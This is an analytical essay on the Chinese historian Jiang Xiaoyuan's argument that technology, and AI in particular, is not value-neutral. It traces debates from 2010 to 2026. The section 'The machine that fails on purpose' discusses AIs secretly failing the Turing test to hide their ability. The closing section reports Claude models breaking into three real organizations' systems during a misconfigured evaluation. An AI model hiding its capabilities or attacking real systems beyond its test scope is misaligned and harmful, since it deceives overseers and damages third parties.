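# Jiang Xiaoyuan's rejection of the claim that technology is value-neutral, applied to AI

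## The view that technology is a neutral tool, and who holds it in China

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原), a Chinese historian of science, argues that technology is not a neutral tool and that some technologies should never be allowed to develop. In July 2017 he debated AI before some 300 people in Shanghai with the sociologist Yu Hai, the brain scientist Lin Longnian and the computer scientist Wei Hui. He was then dean of the school for the history and culture of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and had a new book out on what people should have science do today (《今天让科学做什么》). In Wenhui Bao's transcript of the debate, *人工智能* (2017), Jiang readily accepts the label of technology pessimist.

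The neutral-tool view, which Jiang opposes, is that technology has no values of its own, so whether its results are good or bad depends only on the people who use it. Philosophers also call this the instrumental view. A common example is a knife, which can be used to slice bread or to kill someone, with the user responsible in either case.

People who hold this view usually make three claims. The first is that nothing in a technology itself favours some ends over others. The second is that whether it does good or harm depends only on how people use it. The third is that its makers are not at fault when someone misuses it.

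One of these claims can be false while another is true. Oil companies sold leaded petrol to stop engines from knocking, not to hurt anyone, but it poisoned the air whichever motorist burned it. The harm came from ordinary use, so the claim about effects is false in this case. A gunmaker who designs a rifle to kill can no longer defend the claim about values, but can still argue that the murderer alone is guilty. And a chemist who sells a common solvent to a customer he knows is planning a poisoning shares the blame, even if the solvent itself is neutral. Critics of the neutral-tool view call a technology value-laden when its purpose, design or likely effects already favour some ends, whoever uses it. Showing that a technology is value-laden is not enough to show who is responsible for it.

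### The dispute of 2010

Zhang Kaixun, a researcher in industrial automation, sat on the standing committee of the China Association for Science and Technology, which leads the country's official science popularization. In *探究科学普及的人文内涵* (2010), an essay on the humanistic side of popularization for the journal Science Popularization (科普研究), he described science and technology as "instrumental wisdom" that helps people understand the universe and change the material world. He wrote that this wisdom has no attribute of value or responsibility in itself, and that people are entirely responsible for whatever comes of applying it.

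Zhang argued against calling science and technology a "double-edged sword", a common Chinese image for something that brings both benefit and harm. He thought the image blamed science for harm done by the people who misuse it. Opponents of scientism could use it as a pretext for telling people to pick safer tools and leave science alone. People who misapply a technology could complain about science instead of examining their own stupidity. He also wrote that a false basic idea leads to further errors, much as the axioms of Euclid's *Elements* lead to theorems, until it spoils people's judgement of the future in many fields.

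These are all reasons to wish that people did not believe in the double-edged sword, but they give no reason to think that technology lacks values. Zhang did not promote technology uncritically, though. In the same essay, he gives estimates of about 40 years of oil left, 100 of gas and 150 of coal, and warns that the Earth can no longer repair itself once people abuse modern technology. He wanted people to think harder about what they use science for, and he believed that the neutral-tool view would push them to do so.

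*关于当代科普的人文思考* (Xu Shanyan 2010), another essay from the same year on science popularization and the humanities, was printed with an introductory note that closely follows Zhang's argument and repeats his phrase about instrumental wisdom. According to the note, absurd desires can drive science and technology to do humanity great harm, which again places the fault with the people who have those desires.

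Two better-known figures had made similar claims. The geneticist Yang Huanming, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Science and Technology Daily for an article on synthetic biology and artificial life that if someone uses science for unethical ends, science itself is not at fault. In 2006 the philosopher of science Li Xingmin published a newspaper piece whose title called the negative effects of science a false proposition. The source for both statements is *科学不是人* (2010) by Liu Huajie, a critic of both men. Liu summarizes Li as arguing that bad people cause the so-called negative effects by abusing science and technology, so the effects have nothing to do with science and technology.

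In *论科学中的价值*, an essay on value in science, Li Xingmin argues that values are implicit in the structure of science, and he looks for them in scientific facts, laws, principles, presuppositions and traditions. He therefore rejects the claim that science is value-free, at least as a body of knowledge, but still holds that harm comes from its abuse. He may mean largely internal values, such as those scientists use to judge a theory, which would make the two positions compatible. Because he accepts one claim and rejects the other, they should be treated separately rather than as a single doctrine that "science is neutral".

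### Liu Huajie's reply

Liu Huajie, a philosopher at Peking University, answered Zhang two months later in the same journal. His title means "science is not human", which sounds like an insult in Chinese, and he opened by assuring readers that he didn't intend it as one. He considered Zhang's opinions nothing new and described them as unreflective ideas common among scientists and the public.

Liu first objects that Zhang contradicts himself. Zhang denies that science has any attribute of value, yet a page earlier he had written that the ultimate value of science is humanistic, that it gives people dignity in nature and helps them think about the future. Liu argues that nobody can credit science with good values and then say that it contains none. He also wonders whether Zhang uses "value" in more than one sense, which could resolve the contradiction. A hammer is valuable to a carpenter without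 having any aims, and if Zhang meant only that science is useful, he did not contradict himself. Part of Liu's objection would still be fair, because if people are wholly responsible for the harm, they are wholly responsible for the benefits too, and science deserves no praise for them.

Liu himself argues that human purposes run all through science and technology because they are human activities. He holds that no technology would exist without some concern for value, though that concern need not be a good one. Every idea, theory and technique related to the atomic bomb, he writes, was aimed from the start at killing people or threatening to kill them. The MP18, a German submachine gun of the First World War, and the AK-47 assault rifle were also designed to kill. When people die by such weapons, Liu says, one cannot say that technology is not at fault.

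Liu's objection to value neutrality is hard to answer in the case of weapons, but it applies less widely than Liu suggests. Physicists discovered nuclear fission before any government had a bomb programme, so a defender of neutrality can concede that the bomb is not neutral and still maintain that the physics is. A general-purpose technology is even harder to classify, because its designers may have no single purpose in mind.

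Liu also argues from drug laws. Almost every legal system restricts the production and sale of narcotics, and some ban growing opium poppies, even though this deprives people of the sight of a beautiful flower. If only users were responsible for harm, he argues, drugs and drug trafficking would be blameless and addiction would be the addict's own affair, but no state treats them that way. He adds that chemists share responsibility for the damage, since purification techniques have made modern drugs more dangerous.

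Liu Huajie had made a version of this point a year earlier in *科学传播的三种模型与三个阶段* (2009), an article on models of science communication. He wrote that society already restricts not only some objects but also some knowledge, such as how to synthesize drugs, miniaturize an atomic bomb or write a computer virus. In his view, spreading certain other facts is reasonable only under suitable social conditions. He mentioned the toxicity of thallium, which a student had used to poison people at a university, and the fact that melamine raises the protein reading of milk, which lay behind the Sanlu infant formula scandal.

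Such restrictions do not necessarily prove that drugs, or facts about thallium, are value-laden. A government may control fertilizer that could go into a bomb simply because it distrusts some of the buyers. But the drug laws do show that societies restrict the drugs themselves instead of waiting to punish users for misuse, and that they do so without first settling whether drugs are value-laden. Anyone who argues that only users need regulating because technology is neutral has to explain why narcotics are different.

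Liu agrees with Zhang that responsibility lies entirely with humans, but he asks which humans: politicians or scientists, the rich or the poor, capitalists or their customers? Zhang's "people" covers all of them, so it doesn't identify who is responsible. Liu denies that responsibility for producing knowledge can be separated from responsibility for applying it, and he suspects that the separation is convenient. He predicts that if genetically modified crops someday cause trouble, some scientists will say it was none of their business and then cite the trouble in their next request for funds. He concludes that the people who make science and technology must answer for it or be cowards. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that technology itself cannot escape responsibility, especially since he also says that, strictly, there is no such thing as "technology itself". In the more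 careful version of his view, the makers and users of a technology are to blame, rather than the technology itself.

Liu does not defend the idea that technology is a double-edged sword either, and he hardly ever uses the phrase, partly because he finds it too mild. He writes that people now produce knowledge faster than they can understand or control it, and he compares humanity to a baby surrounded by a growing heap of pebbles, toys, razor blades, sulphuric acid, anthrax powder and nuclear buttons.

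Near the end, Jiang admitted that over ten years earlier he would have agreed with Zhang completely. He was then influenced by positivism, which ties knowledge to observation and logic and separates it from values, and he had found plenty of reasons to see technology as a neutral tool. He did not expect the two sides to understand each other soon.

### Jiang among the critics of scientism

The background to this exchange was an older quarrel over scientism, the belief that science is the highest form of knowledge and can solve every problem. In *概论科学主义与反科学主义*, a survey of the quarrel, Xiao Xianjing (2002) described one camp that wanted to promote scientism because Chinese science was still so undeveloped, and another that regarded the word as a pejorative for something to criticize. Chen Jun (2003), a defender of scientism, accused its critics in *“反科学主义”对中国现代化的危害* of borrowing abstract concepts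 from the West to revive Confucian culture, and of harming China's modernization. In that climate, saying that technology has bad effects of its own could sound like an attack on national development, which helps explain why Zhang worried about giving opponents of scientism a pretext.

Wu Guosheng (2016), in *当代中国的科学传播*, divided the camps by profession. He described official popularization, led by Zhang's association, as statist, utilitarian and scientistic. Those who challenge it under the name of "science communication" are mainly historians and philosophers of science. Wu and Liu both worked in the philosophy department at Peking University. Jiang fits the description of the challengers because he is a historian of science who wants the public to see science as a source of danger.

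That connection is one of outlook and does not show that Jiang Xiaoyuan shares Liu's arguments. Liu's reply cites an ally named Jiang Jinsong but never mentions Jiang Xiaoyuan. In the 2017 debate, Jiang Xiaoyuan argued from Einstein's part in the atomic bomb and did not use the examples of the rifles or the drug laws.

Other Chinese scholars also reject neutrality. Liu Dachun, in *现代科技的伦理反思*, an essay on the ethics of modern technology, holds that technology carries values and that people who regard it as a mere tool are evading human responsibility. Zhang had recommended the neutral-tool view for the opposite reason, that it makes people face their responsibility. Liu Dachun thinks pessimists who see technology as an enslaver are evading responsibility too. Academic philosophy of technology has meanwhile moved on to practical questions. Liu Baojie (2026) writes in *中国技术哲学的历史发展与现实理据*, a history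 of the field in China, that the philosopher Chen Changshu was already calling for research on the value of technology in 1983, though Chen mostly meant its economic, social and scientific usefulness. Recent topics include two that make little sense if technology cannot carry values. Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human values, and value-sensitive design brings ethical aims into engineering from the beginning.

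The neutral-tool view seems to have remained common outside philosophy departments, although the evidence is limited to individual statements and one critic's impression, without a survey. In the 2017 debate, Lin Longnian said outright that users, not scientists, cause the harm. Wenhui Bao (2017) printed the audience's questions the day after the transcript. One of its reporters, Li Siwen, started from the premise that science is in itself neither good nor evil and asked why Lin expected the good to win. She did not ask whether the premise was true, and Lin did not defend it.

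### "Tool" as a fact and as a goal

In July 2026, Wen Ping (2026) called for technology to remain a tool of humans forever in *让技术永远成为人的工具*, a commentary published under a pen name in the Communist Party's theoretical journal Qiushi. The title sounds like Zhang's doctrine, and Wen comes close to it in one sentence, writing that however refined the algorithm, AI is still in essence materialized labour and an extension of human intellect. Wen takes this from Marx, who held that machines extend human powers and should not become a force that rules people.

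Most of the commentary treats being a tool as a goal for technology. Wen wants technology to return to its place as a tool, which implies that it has left that place or is leaving it. The dangers Wen lists are also effects of normal use and require no bad actor. People come to describe their own growth in the language of parameters, user profiles replace the effort of understanding another person, and algorithms distribute information and opportunities by rules the public can neither understand nor question. Nine days later, in the overseas edition of People's Daily, Wang Meihua (2026) gave a reason why AI might not remain a tool in *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*. Wang wrote that the abacus, the calculator and the search engine all relieved people of mental drudgery, but generative AI is the first such invention to enter creation and critical thought and try to replace them.

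Wen's remedies largely contradict the neutral-tool view. Wen calls for ethics review from research through to deployment, asks developers to build a people-centred orientation into every stage, and wants companies held to account. The first two would be pointless if design could not favour some ends over others, and the third is inconsistent with the claim that makers bear no blame. Wen also quotes Xi Jinping's speech of 8 July 2026, in which Xi said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident. Zhang had tried to end the use of that metaphor sixteen years earlier.

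In the academic paper *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*, Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026) similarly argue that what is possible in AI is not always what people ought to do. They recommend assessing decisions in advance and pausing at stages to reconsider. Like Wen, they appeal to the traditional Chinese idea that the Way, the right order of things, should govern technique. Wen does not go nearly as far as Jiang, however. Wen writes that AI deserves to be embraced with open arms, and every safeguard Wen proposes assumes that development will go on.

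## Jiang's argument, from the atomic bomb to artificial intelligence

The debate took place on 8 July 2017, as the last event in a lecture series on space, the polar regions, the deep sea and the internet. Less than two months earlier, AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0. Wei Hui of Fudan University lectured on the state of AI, and then Yu Hai, also of Fudan, led a discussion with Wei, Jiang and Lin Longnian of East China Normal University.

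Wei had reservations about AI too. According to Wenhui Bao, he told the audience that most of the field's predictions had failed or come true decades late. He said a computer would break down if given a school word problem: a cage holds chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 30 legs, so how many are there of each? Current chatbots can solve this. Wei also listed four social risks: a few people could monopolize the technology, workers could lose their jobs, private information could leak, and drones or driverless cars could get out of control. Jiang and Wei therefore agreed that AI was dangerous, but disagreed about whether the dangers were a reason to hold back.

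### The case for stopping at the source

Jiang gave his general argument in reply to Lin. Yu had said that survival is the highest principle for human society, and that AI would violate that principle if it led to extinction. Lin answered that extinction was not certain, because there was a 50% chance that humans would destroy the machines and an equal chance that the machines would destroy humans. He gave no basis for these figures. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone should develop the machines.

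In Wenhui Bao's transcript, Jiang argues that people used to think of science and technology as perfect and infinitely good, but must now take the dangers into account. He describes technology as a double-edged sword whose harmful edge keeps growing relative to the other. He concludes that people must stop some technologies before they develop, instead of regulating them once they are in use.

Everyone on the stage would have agreed that technology brings danger. Lin himself said that the problem of the double-edged sword would always exist. Jiang's claim that the harms are growing faster than the benefits is much harder to show, and he offered no measurements. The benefits have grown too, since vaccines and fertilizers have saved enormous numbers of lives. His claim is more plausible if it is about the worst that could happen. Before 1945 no weapon could destroy a city in a moment, and no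 benefit could make up for extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy it.

Even then, Jiang's argument for stopping technologies at the source does not show which ones to stop. Like the drug laws, it also doesn't depend on technology being value-laden, because someone who thinks all tools are neutral could still want to prevent one that would let a single careless user kill everybody.

Jiang often complained that people thought too highly of science. In a lecture that Wenhui Bao printed in February 2017, he urged Chinese academics to stop kneeling before the impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles. He had come to the subject through research with Mu Yunqiu on the science fiction that the journal *Nature* publishes. He argued that *Nature* owed its mythical standing in China partly to clever marketing, and said that ten years earlier the Chinese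 Academy of Sciences and some universities had paid 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for an article in it.

Jiang went further in the debate when Lin said that philosophy retreats wherever science arrives. He replied that science may not provide the truth, and that Stephen Hawking had handed many fields back to the philosophers in *The Grand Design*. Hawking is a strange source to cite, because he and his co-author, Leonard Mlodinow, declare at the start of that book that philosophy is dead. They hold that people know the world only through models, but they prefer models that agree with observation. So, contrary to what Jiang suggested, they don't consider every picture of the world equally good. Jiang's argument doesn't need Hawking, because an experiment can show what a machine does but not whether anyone should build it.

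### Einstein and the atomic bomb

Jiang made his clearest claim that a technology can be bad in itself when Lin objected that other countries would develop AI if China did not. Jiang conceded this and compared the situation with that of the atomic bomb. He said Einstein had pushed for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, by writing to President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany was working on such a weapon and would threaten the free world. Late in life, Einstein signed a declaration demanding a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. According to Jiang, Einstein had realized that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had pushed for it only because he had no choice.

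The letter of 2 August 1939 partly supports this account. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted most of it, and Einstein signed it. He told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He wanted the government to keep in contact with physicists, secure a supply of ore and help speed up their experiments. He did not ask the government to build a bomb, and he did not mention the free world. The Manhattan Project began only in 1942, and Einstein had no part in it, since the US Army considered him a security risk.

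The declaration was the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Bertrand Russell drafted. Einstein signed it days before his death in April 1955, and Russell released it that July. Jiang misdescribes what the signatories wanted. They mainly opposed war itself, warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urging governments to settle all their disputes peacefully. They thought an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons would be useful but not enough, because both sides would start making the bombs again as soon as war broke out.

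Einstein's own remarks are better evidence of regret. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would not have lifted a finger had he known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. The chemist Linus Pauling wrote in his diary in 1954 that Einstein had called signing the letter his one great mistake, but had said there was some justification because the Germans might have made the bomb. These remarks fit Jiang's claim that Einstein felt he had no choice, but they don't show that he thought the bomb evil in itself, since he could regret signing the letter without believing that.

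Even the ban that Jiang describes does little to support his argument, because it is a ban on use, which someone who thinks technology is a neutral tool could also support. His wording is also ambiguous. He called 这件事情 ("this matter" or "this affair") evil, so he may have been condemning the decision to build the bomb rather than the bomb itself. In that case he was blaming people, which is consistent with the neutral-tool view.

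Liu Huajie's argument from the purpose of weapons would support Jiang's position better than Einstein's regret does. But the bomb has had a few uses besides killing. In 1966 Soviet engineers exploded a nuclear device underground to seal a burning gas well, and governments keep bombs to deter attacks. The bomb is value-laden, but "evil in itself" is therefore too strong a description even for it, and a general-purpose technology such as AI is even harder to judge by its design.

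### What cannot be avoided

In his new book, Jiang divided science and technology into four classes, two of which he described in the debate. Both cover highly controversial work. One is for work that does not need doing, and the other, where he put AI, is for work that people now have no choice but to do. The remaining two classes may cover work that nobody disputes, but that is a guess.

Jiang called AI unavoidable for military reasons. He said that Americans were keenest on AI for military use, and that this resembled the development of the atomic bomb. If China developed military AI, he said, it should do so in the same spirit as "two bombs, one satellite", the Chinese name for the programme that tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

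This seems to contradict his demand to stop technologies at the source, since nobody can stop a technology that they are forced to develop. He said only that *some* technologies must be stopped and did not name AI in that sentence, but he had just asked why anyone should develop thinking machines. The two statements are consistent if he believed that AI would be better left undeveloped and that China should work on it only as far as its rivals made this necessary.

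If so, the same technology can move from one class to another when circumstances change. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who later signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on the bomb. For him, work on the same bomb had gone from unavoidable to unnecessary. Jiang's classes depend on both what people think of a technology and whether they are under pressure to develop it, so anyone who uses the classes has to keep checking whether that pressure is still there.

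The military reason also doesn't apply to most uses of AI. No military threat forces a factory to replace its inspectors with machines, for example. Jiang was more willing to oppose civilian uses, but he asked for much less than a ban.

### Jobs

Jiang said that China led the world in using industrial robots, but that large numbers of workers might lose their jobs before society was ready. He thought robots were worth considering if they brought a new generation of production technology. If they only cut costs, he argued, local governments should not encourage them or adopt policies that favour them, because the losses could outweigh the gains.

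This is a sensible question to ask an official who wants to promote automation, but an odd one for an opponent of the neutral-tool view to raise, because asking it means judging a robot by the buyer's reasons. The same mechanical arm may improve the product in one factory and only save wages in another, but a worker who loses her job to it is unemployed in both cases.

Si Lu, an audience member and personnel manager at a power equipment company, said that its solar panel factory in Hangzhou had introduced robot arms and cut one workshop from more than 300 people to 80. Efficiency had risen, Si said, but the remaining workers were less meticulous than those of twenty or thirty years before, and inspections often missed faults. Wei answered that many factories were short of workers every Spring Festival, when migrants went home, and that Chinese industry might have to bear the pain of job losses.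 As with leaded petrol, the harm came from ordinary use of the technology rather than misuse.

Jiang's main argument about jobs responds to AI experts' standard reassurance that new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones. He said the same experts also predict that AI will be able to do more than 90% of jobs, and he asked whether the new jobs are part of that 90%.

Whether the experts have contradicted themselves depends on what the 90% refers to. If it means 90% of the jobs that exist today, it doesn't cover new ones, and there is no contradiction. In 1900 about four in ten American workers were on farms, and now fewer than two in a hundred are, but the farm workers' descendants found other work. If it means 90% of all jobs, including those not yet invented, the reassurance is hard to defend. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs and AI takes 90 of them. If AI can also do 90% of the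 new jobs, the economy must create 900 of them to employ the 90 displaced people, which means the total amount of work must grow tenfold.

Jiang is right that what happened to farm workers may not happen again. A tractor could not do the office jobs that farmers' children took up, but a program that learns may be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones. But he concludes too quickly that AI will do what it can do. Employers may keep people where they are cheaper, where the law requires them, or where customers prefer them. The contradiction also exists only if the same experts make both claims, and Wei did not. His lecture gave a figure of half of 750 occupations within twenty years, which he credited to Hawking, but he suspected that it didn't fully account for how complicated jobs such as driving a taxi or guiding tourists are.

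Jiang also said that mass unemployment would inevitably make society unstable, that nobody could reverse this, and that AI might even destroy humanity in the end. In his answer to Si, he explained that some people expect a population without work to be comfortable and creative, but people with unlimited time could also spend it accumulating grievances, and existing institutions and moral codes might not withstand this. Such instability is possible but not inevitable. Pensioners, for example, have plenty of free time and seldom cause unrest. Much would depend on whether people without jobs still had an income and a respected place in society.

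Jiang did not explain how an unstable society leads to AI destroying humanity. The novelist Liu Cixin described one possible connection at a forum on science fiction and technology in March 2026. He said people may first hand over repetitive and less important work and powers, and AI may then gradually spread into more important decisions until it has taken over much or even most of what humans do. That would explain how people who lose their jobs could also lose control, but not why AI would kill them.

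### Merging with machines

Zhou Meijiang, who worked for an aerospace company, asked whether humans and AI might evolve together instead of being opponents. Jiang replied that merging with machines might be no more than a gentle way of eliminating humans. Some people say that it will turn humans into gods, he said, but once the two are joined, someone or something may control how people think. He gave the example of memory implants, which he said were among the first projects people discussed. Our knowledge of ourselves rests on memory, so a person with implanted memories might no longer know who he was.

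He used "eliminate" in an unusual sense, since the bodies would go on living and only the people they had been would disappear. This relies on the idea, familiar in philosophy since John Locke, that memory makes someone the same person over time. Few people would accept that idea completely. A mother with severe amnesia is still her children's mother, and ordinary memories contain many mistakes that no one implanted.

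Jiang's worry about control, however, does not depend on Locke. Someone who could write another person's memories could make her want almost anything and believe the wish was her own, and she could hardly object to a change she could not detect. This is a strong reason to be wary of devices that write to memory. It does not apply to a cochlear implant, which sends sound signals to the auditory nerve, so it is not an argument against every kind of merging.

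### The machine that fails on purpose

Jiang also suggested that AI systems with bad intentions might secretly agree to fail the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Machines that could pass but deliberately failed would avoid alarming anyone.

He already held this idea in April 2015, when Liu Liyuan interviewed him for a Wenhui Bao article on whether AI would become humanity's "terminator". He said that AI and bioengineering were the two most dangerous things that humans were doing. He rejected the argument that a machine can never surpass the people who made it, because no theorem proves this and children are often cleverer than their parents. He also rejected the idea, which Isaac Asimov had supposed in his fiction, that the size of a robot's body limits its intelligence, because a robot connected to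 the internet could draw on thousands of other computers.

Jiang's own modest evidence came from a board-game program that studied expert games online. It had improved until he won fewer than 20% of his games against it. Then he found a Ming dynasty line of play that was missing from the databases, and his share of wins rose to 70%. He wondered whether such a program could make up a rule for itself, such as learning from an opponent after repeated defeats. He said that would be frightening but admitted there was hardly any evidence for it. By the time of the debate, AlphaGo was training partly on games against itself, as Wei explained in his lecture. Its engineers had chosen this method, so AlphaGo had not made up its own rule as Jiang feared, but it no longer depended entirely on records of human games.

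In 2015, Jiang worried most that people might not notice a dangerous change until it was too late. The Turing test example supports him on one point. A test of ability is reliable only if whoever takes it is trying to pass, so a failure can't prove that a machine is harmless. But failure isn't evidence that a machine is hiding its ability either, or we would have to suspect every simple appliance. An incapable machine and a capable one that is hiding would both fail, so the result doesn't change the relative odds of the two.

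Jiang made all these remarks in 2015 and 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT appeared, so he was not judging the chatbots that people use now. Those chatbots have not followed the scenario he described. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like a particular kind of person.

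## Whether users alone are to blame for the harm

During the 2017 debate, Yu Hai pointed out that ethical rules already limit research on cloning. He asked whether scientists should consider the consequences when a technology may break basic moral limits, or whether they still put scientific truth above everything else. According to Wenhui Bao's transcript, Lin Longnian replied that the people who use science, not scientists, undoubtedly cause the harm. He added that fear of science does nothing to help a nation survive, and that society will not stop developing because people are afraid of it.

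This is Zhang Kaixun's view in fewer words, and there is a good case for it. Blame normally depends on what someone knew and could control. A chemist who discovers a compound can't foresee everything people will do with it, but a poisoner knows what he is doing. The same is true of much of the harm people do with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people had tried to use its Claude models for fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and cyberattacks, among other things. Other customers use the same models for ordinary work, so the difference is mainly in what the users wanted.

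Researchers at Jiang's institute have also called for more attention to users. Yan Hongxiu and Yang Yingyu (2024) write in *生成式人工智能时代的使用者伦理研究* that discussions of governing generative AI have concentrated on companies and states and neglected the ethics of users. But they also say that users shape the technology together with its designers, so they hold users responsible alongside the makers.

Lin does exclude the makers from blame, which is harder to defend. In the same debate, Wei Hui gave the example of a driverless car that looks up the colour of a traffic light on a website, because a camera can confuse the light with other red and green objects. If someone hacked the website and changed the signal, the car would crash. Wei said that a designer who had never tried this method would try it anyway. The hacker would be guilty of causing the crash, but so would a designer who knew of the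 danger and ignored it. If the car crashed without a hacker, it would be hard to identify a guilty user, since nobody was driving.

Lin's other argument concerned his own work. He told Jiang that brain scientists kill animals to study consciousness. He said this is evil, as Jiang's reasoning would imply, but that the knowledge can save patients with brain diseases. Jiang had said nothing about animals, and he did not address the point.

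The example contradicts Lin's claim that only users do harm, because the scientist kills the animal himself before anyone uses the results. It is instead an argument that some harms are worth causing. Many people would accept that about medical research, where researchers know roughly how many mice they will kill and which disease they hope to treat. Nobody can make such an estimate for a new kind of AI, so the example doesn't show whether the benefits would justify the harm.

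### What survival so far shows

In Wenhui Bao's record of the audience's questions, the reporter Li Siwen asked Lin why he expected the good that people do with science to outweigh the evil. Lin answered that humanity had invented weapons of mass destruction and had still not died out. He believed that it would survive and that, if it did die out, humans were unlikely to be the cause. Species had become extinct before, he said, but always because of their environment and never because of a species itself.

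Humanity's survival is evidence against the most extreme fears. If nuclear weapons had carried a 10% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting the 72 years from 1945 to the debate. With a 1% annual risk, the chance would have been almost one in two, so survival would not be surprising. But at that rate, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting another 500 years. There is also a selection effect, because nobody would be left to hold a debate after an extinction. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence.

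Humanity's survival doesn't settle Li's question either, because a technology could do far more evil than good without threatening the species. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people but didn't threaten it.

Lin's claim about extinctions is wrong if he meant that no species has ever wiped out another, since sailors and the animals they brought killed off the dodo. If he meant that no species has wiped itself out, he may be right, but no earlier species had hydrogen bombs. He had also told Jiang there was a 50% chance that machines would destroy humans. Humans would have built those machines, so it is hard to see how he could also think humanity was unlikely to destroy itself.

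The nuclear record supports the neutral-tool view in one respect, since it shows that people with terrible weapons can restrain themselves. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. But a faulty warning system had put him in that position. If he had believed it, there could have been a nuclear war that nobody wanted.

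### Blaming the system

Yuan Wei, who teaches Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, offers a version of the neutral-tool view that deals better with harm from ordinary use. In *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, Yuan (2021) argues that the benefits and risks of AI both come from how people use it. That use depends in turn on the mode of production, the Marxist term for how a society organizes work and who owns the means of doing it.

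He starts by ruling out AI itself as a danger. He writes that AI has no purposes, cannot create anything beyond what its algorithm allows, and does not understand what it is doing. AlphaGo, for example, did not know it was playing Go. He concludes that AI is only an upgraded machine, "machine 2.0", and cannot rule over humans.

Yuan therefore thinks the effects of AI depend on who owns it. Under capitalism, he expects owners to use AI to replace workers, sell private information, give themselves superhuman abilities and build weapons that could destroy humanity. Under socialism, he thinks, the same machines would give everyone more free time. Smaller risks would remain, such as people using AI to attack each other in personal quarrels, but society could control them. He quotes Marx's remark that the conflicts around machinery come from its capitalist application and not from machinery itself.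 He concludes that China has already removed the source of the major risks and should seize the chance to develop AI.

Yuan defends the neutrality of the machine, but he blames a system rather than individuals. Zhang had wanted people who misapply technology to examine their own stupidity. Yuan argues that a factory owner can be intelligent and kind and still dismiss his workers, because a competitor with cheaper robots would otherwise put him out of business. Yuan's account explains job losses better than Zhang's does.

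Yuan's confidence in socialism is much harder to accept. The Soviet Union owned the Chernobyl nuclear plant and no shareholder sought a profit from it, but public ownership did not remove the danger, and a reactor exploded in 1986. International experts at first mainly blamed the operators, but later gave more weight to the reactor's design. Jiang had also addressed his warning about robots to Chinese local governments. Yuan could answer that China still has many private companies, but then capitalist application exists in China too, and he can't say that the country has already removed the major risks.

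### Whose values the technology carries

Shang Huping of Tianjin University and Liu Hongmei of Nankai University also reject the claim that technology is value-neutral, but for a different reason than Jiang. In *西方“技术的价值中立”理想与国家治理使用中的“卫道”悖论* (2025), they argue that Western countries preach neutrality to sell their technology abroad, while the technology itself defends Western political systems. They think the idea of neutrality once freed technology from the control of the church but later became an ideology.

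They tested this on ChatGPT. In April 2023 they gave it six statements about the Soviet Union, for example that its "people's democratic dictatorship" was an effective form of democracy and that its Communists had formed a culture of serving the people. ChatGPT disputed all six, citing the lack of competitive elections, corruption and other faults. In May 2024 they repeated the test on a newer version with six topics about Iran, and again counted every answer as negative.

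Shang and Liu got a different result when they asked about individual users. They asked whether ChatGPT would welcome and serve the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, members of the Communist Party, the Russian official Sergei Shoigu and members of Hamas. It answered that it could not grant anyone access, or that it did not favour supporters of any party. They conclude that technology is biased towards the state that created it but neutral towards individual users.

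The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. It included no matching questions about the United States or another Western country, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was harsher towards Western rivals. A negative answer may also be correct, since the Soviet Union did lack competitive elections. One of the topics for Iran was how its vetting of candidates affects political participation, and an answer that mentioned no drawbacks would be strange. The most suspicious result is that ChatGPT brought up ethnic inequality and tension in response to the plainly true statement that the Soviet Union's more than 100 peoples had their own customs. A chatbot's assurance that it treats everyone equally also gives individual users little evidence that it does.

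Their broader idea is still plausible. Developers choose the text a model learns from and which answers to reward, so the model can easily pick up their political assumptions. If it does, the developers have influenced what users read, even if neither they nor the users intend harm.

Critics of neutrality differ widely, as the case of a Chinese-built model shows. Shang and Liu would welcome such a model because they want China to develop technology based on its own way of governing and export it, so that other countries gradually come to accept Chinese governance by using the technology. They therefore don't object to value-laden technology if the values are Chinese. Another government could use their argument to keep Chinese models out, and they give no reason why it shouldn't.

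Jiang said nothing in the debate to suggest that a model would be safer if Chinese engineers built it. Job losses and implanted memories would be just as bad whoever built it, and he made an exception for military AI because of what China's rivals were doing. For Yuan, the values lie in the economic system around the model, so he would expect harm if an American company ran a Chinese model and benefits if a Chinese public hospital ran the same one.

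### Break-ins that nobody intended

In July 2026 Zhu Konglin, whose students use AI in their research, told People's Daily (2026) that AI is neither good nor evil in itself and that its risks come from how people and AI interact. An interaction can go wrong because of what the AI does as well as what the user does, so this is not quite the neutral-tool view, though it sounds like it. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a case in which an interaction went wrong because of what the AI did.

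Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The models broke into the real systems of three organizations. One reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

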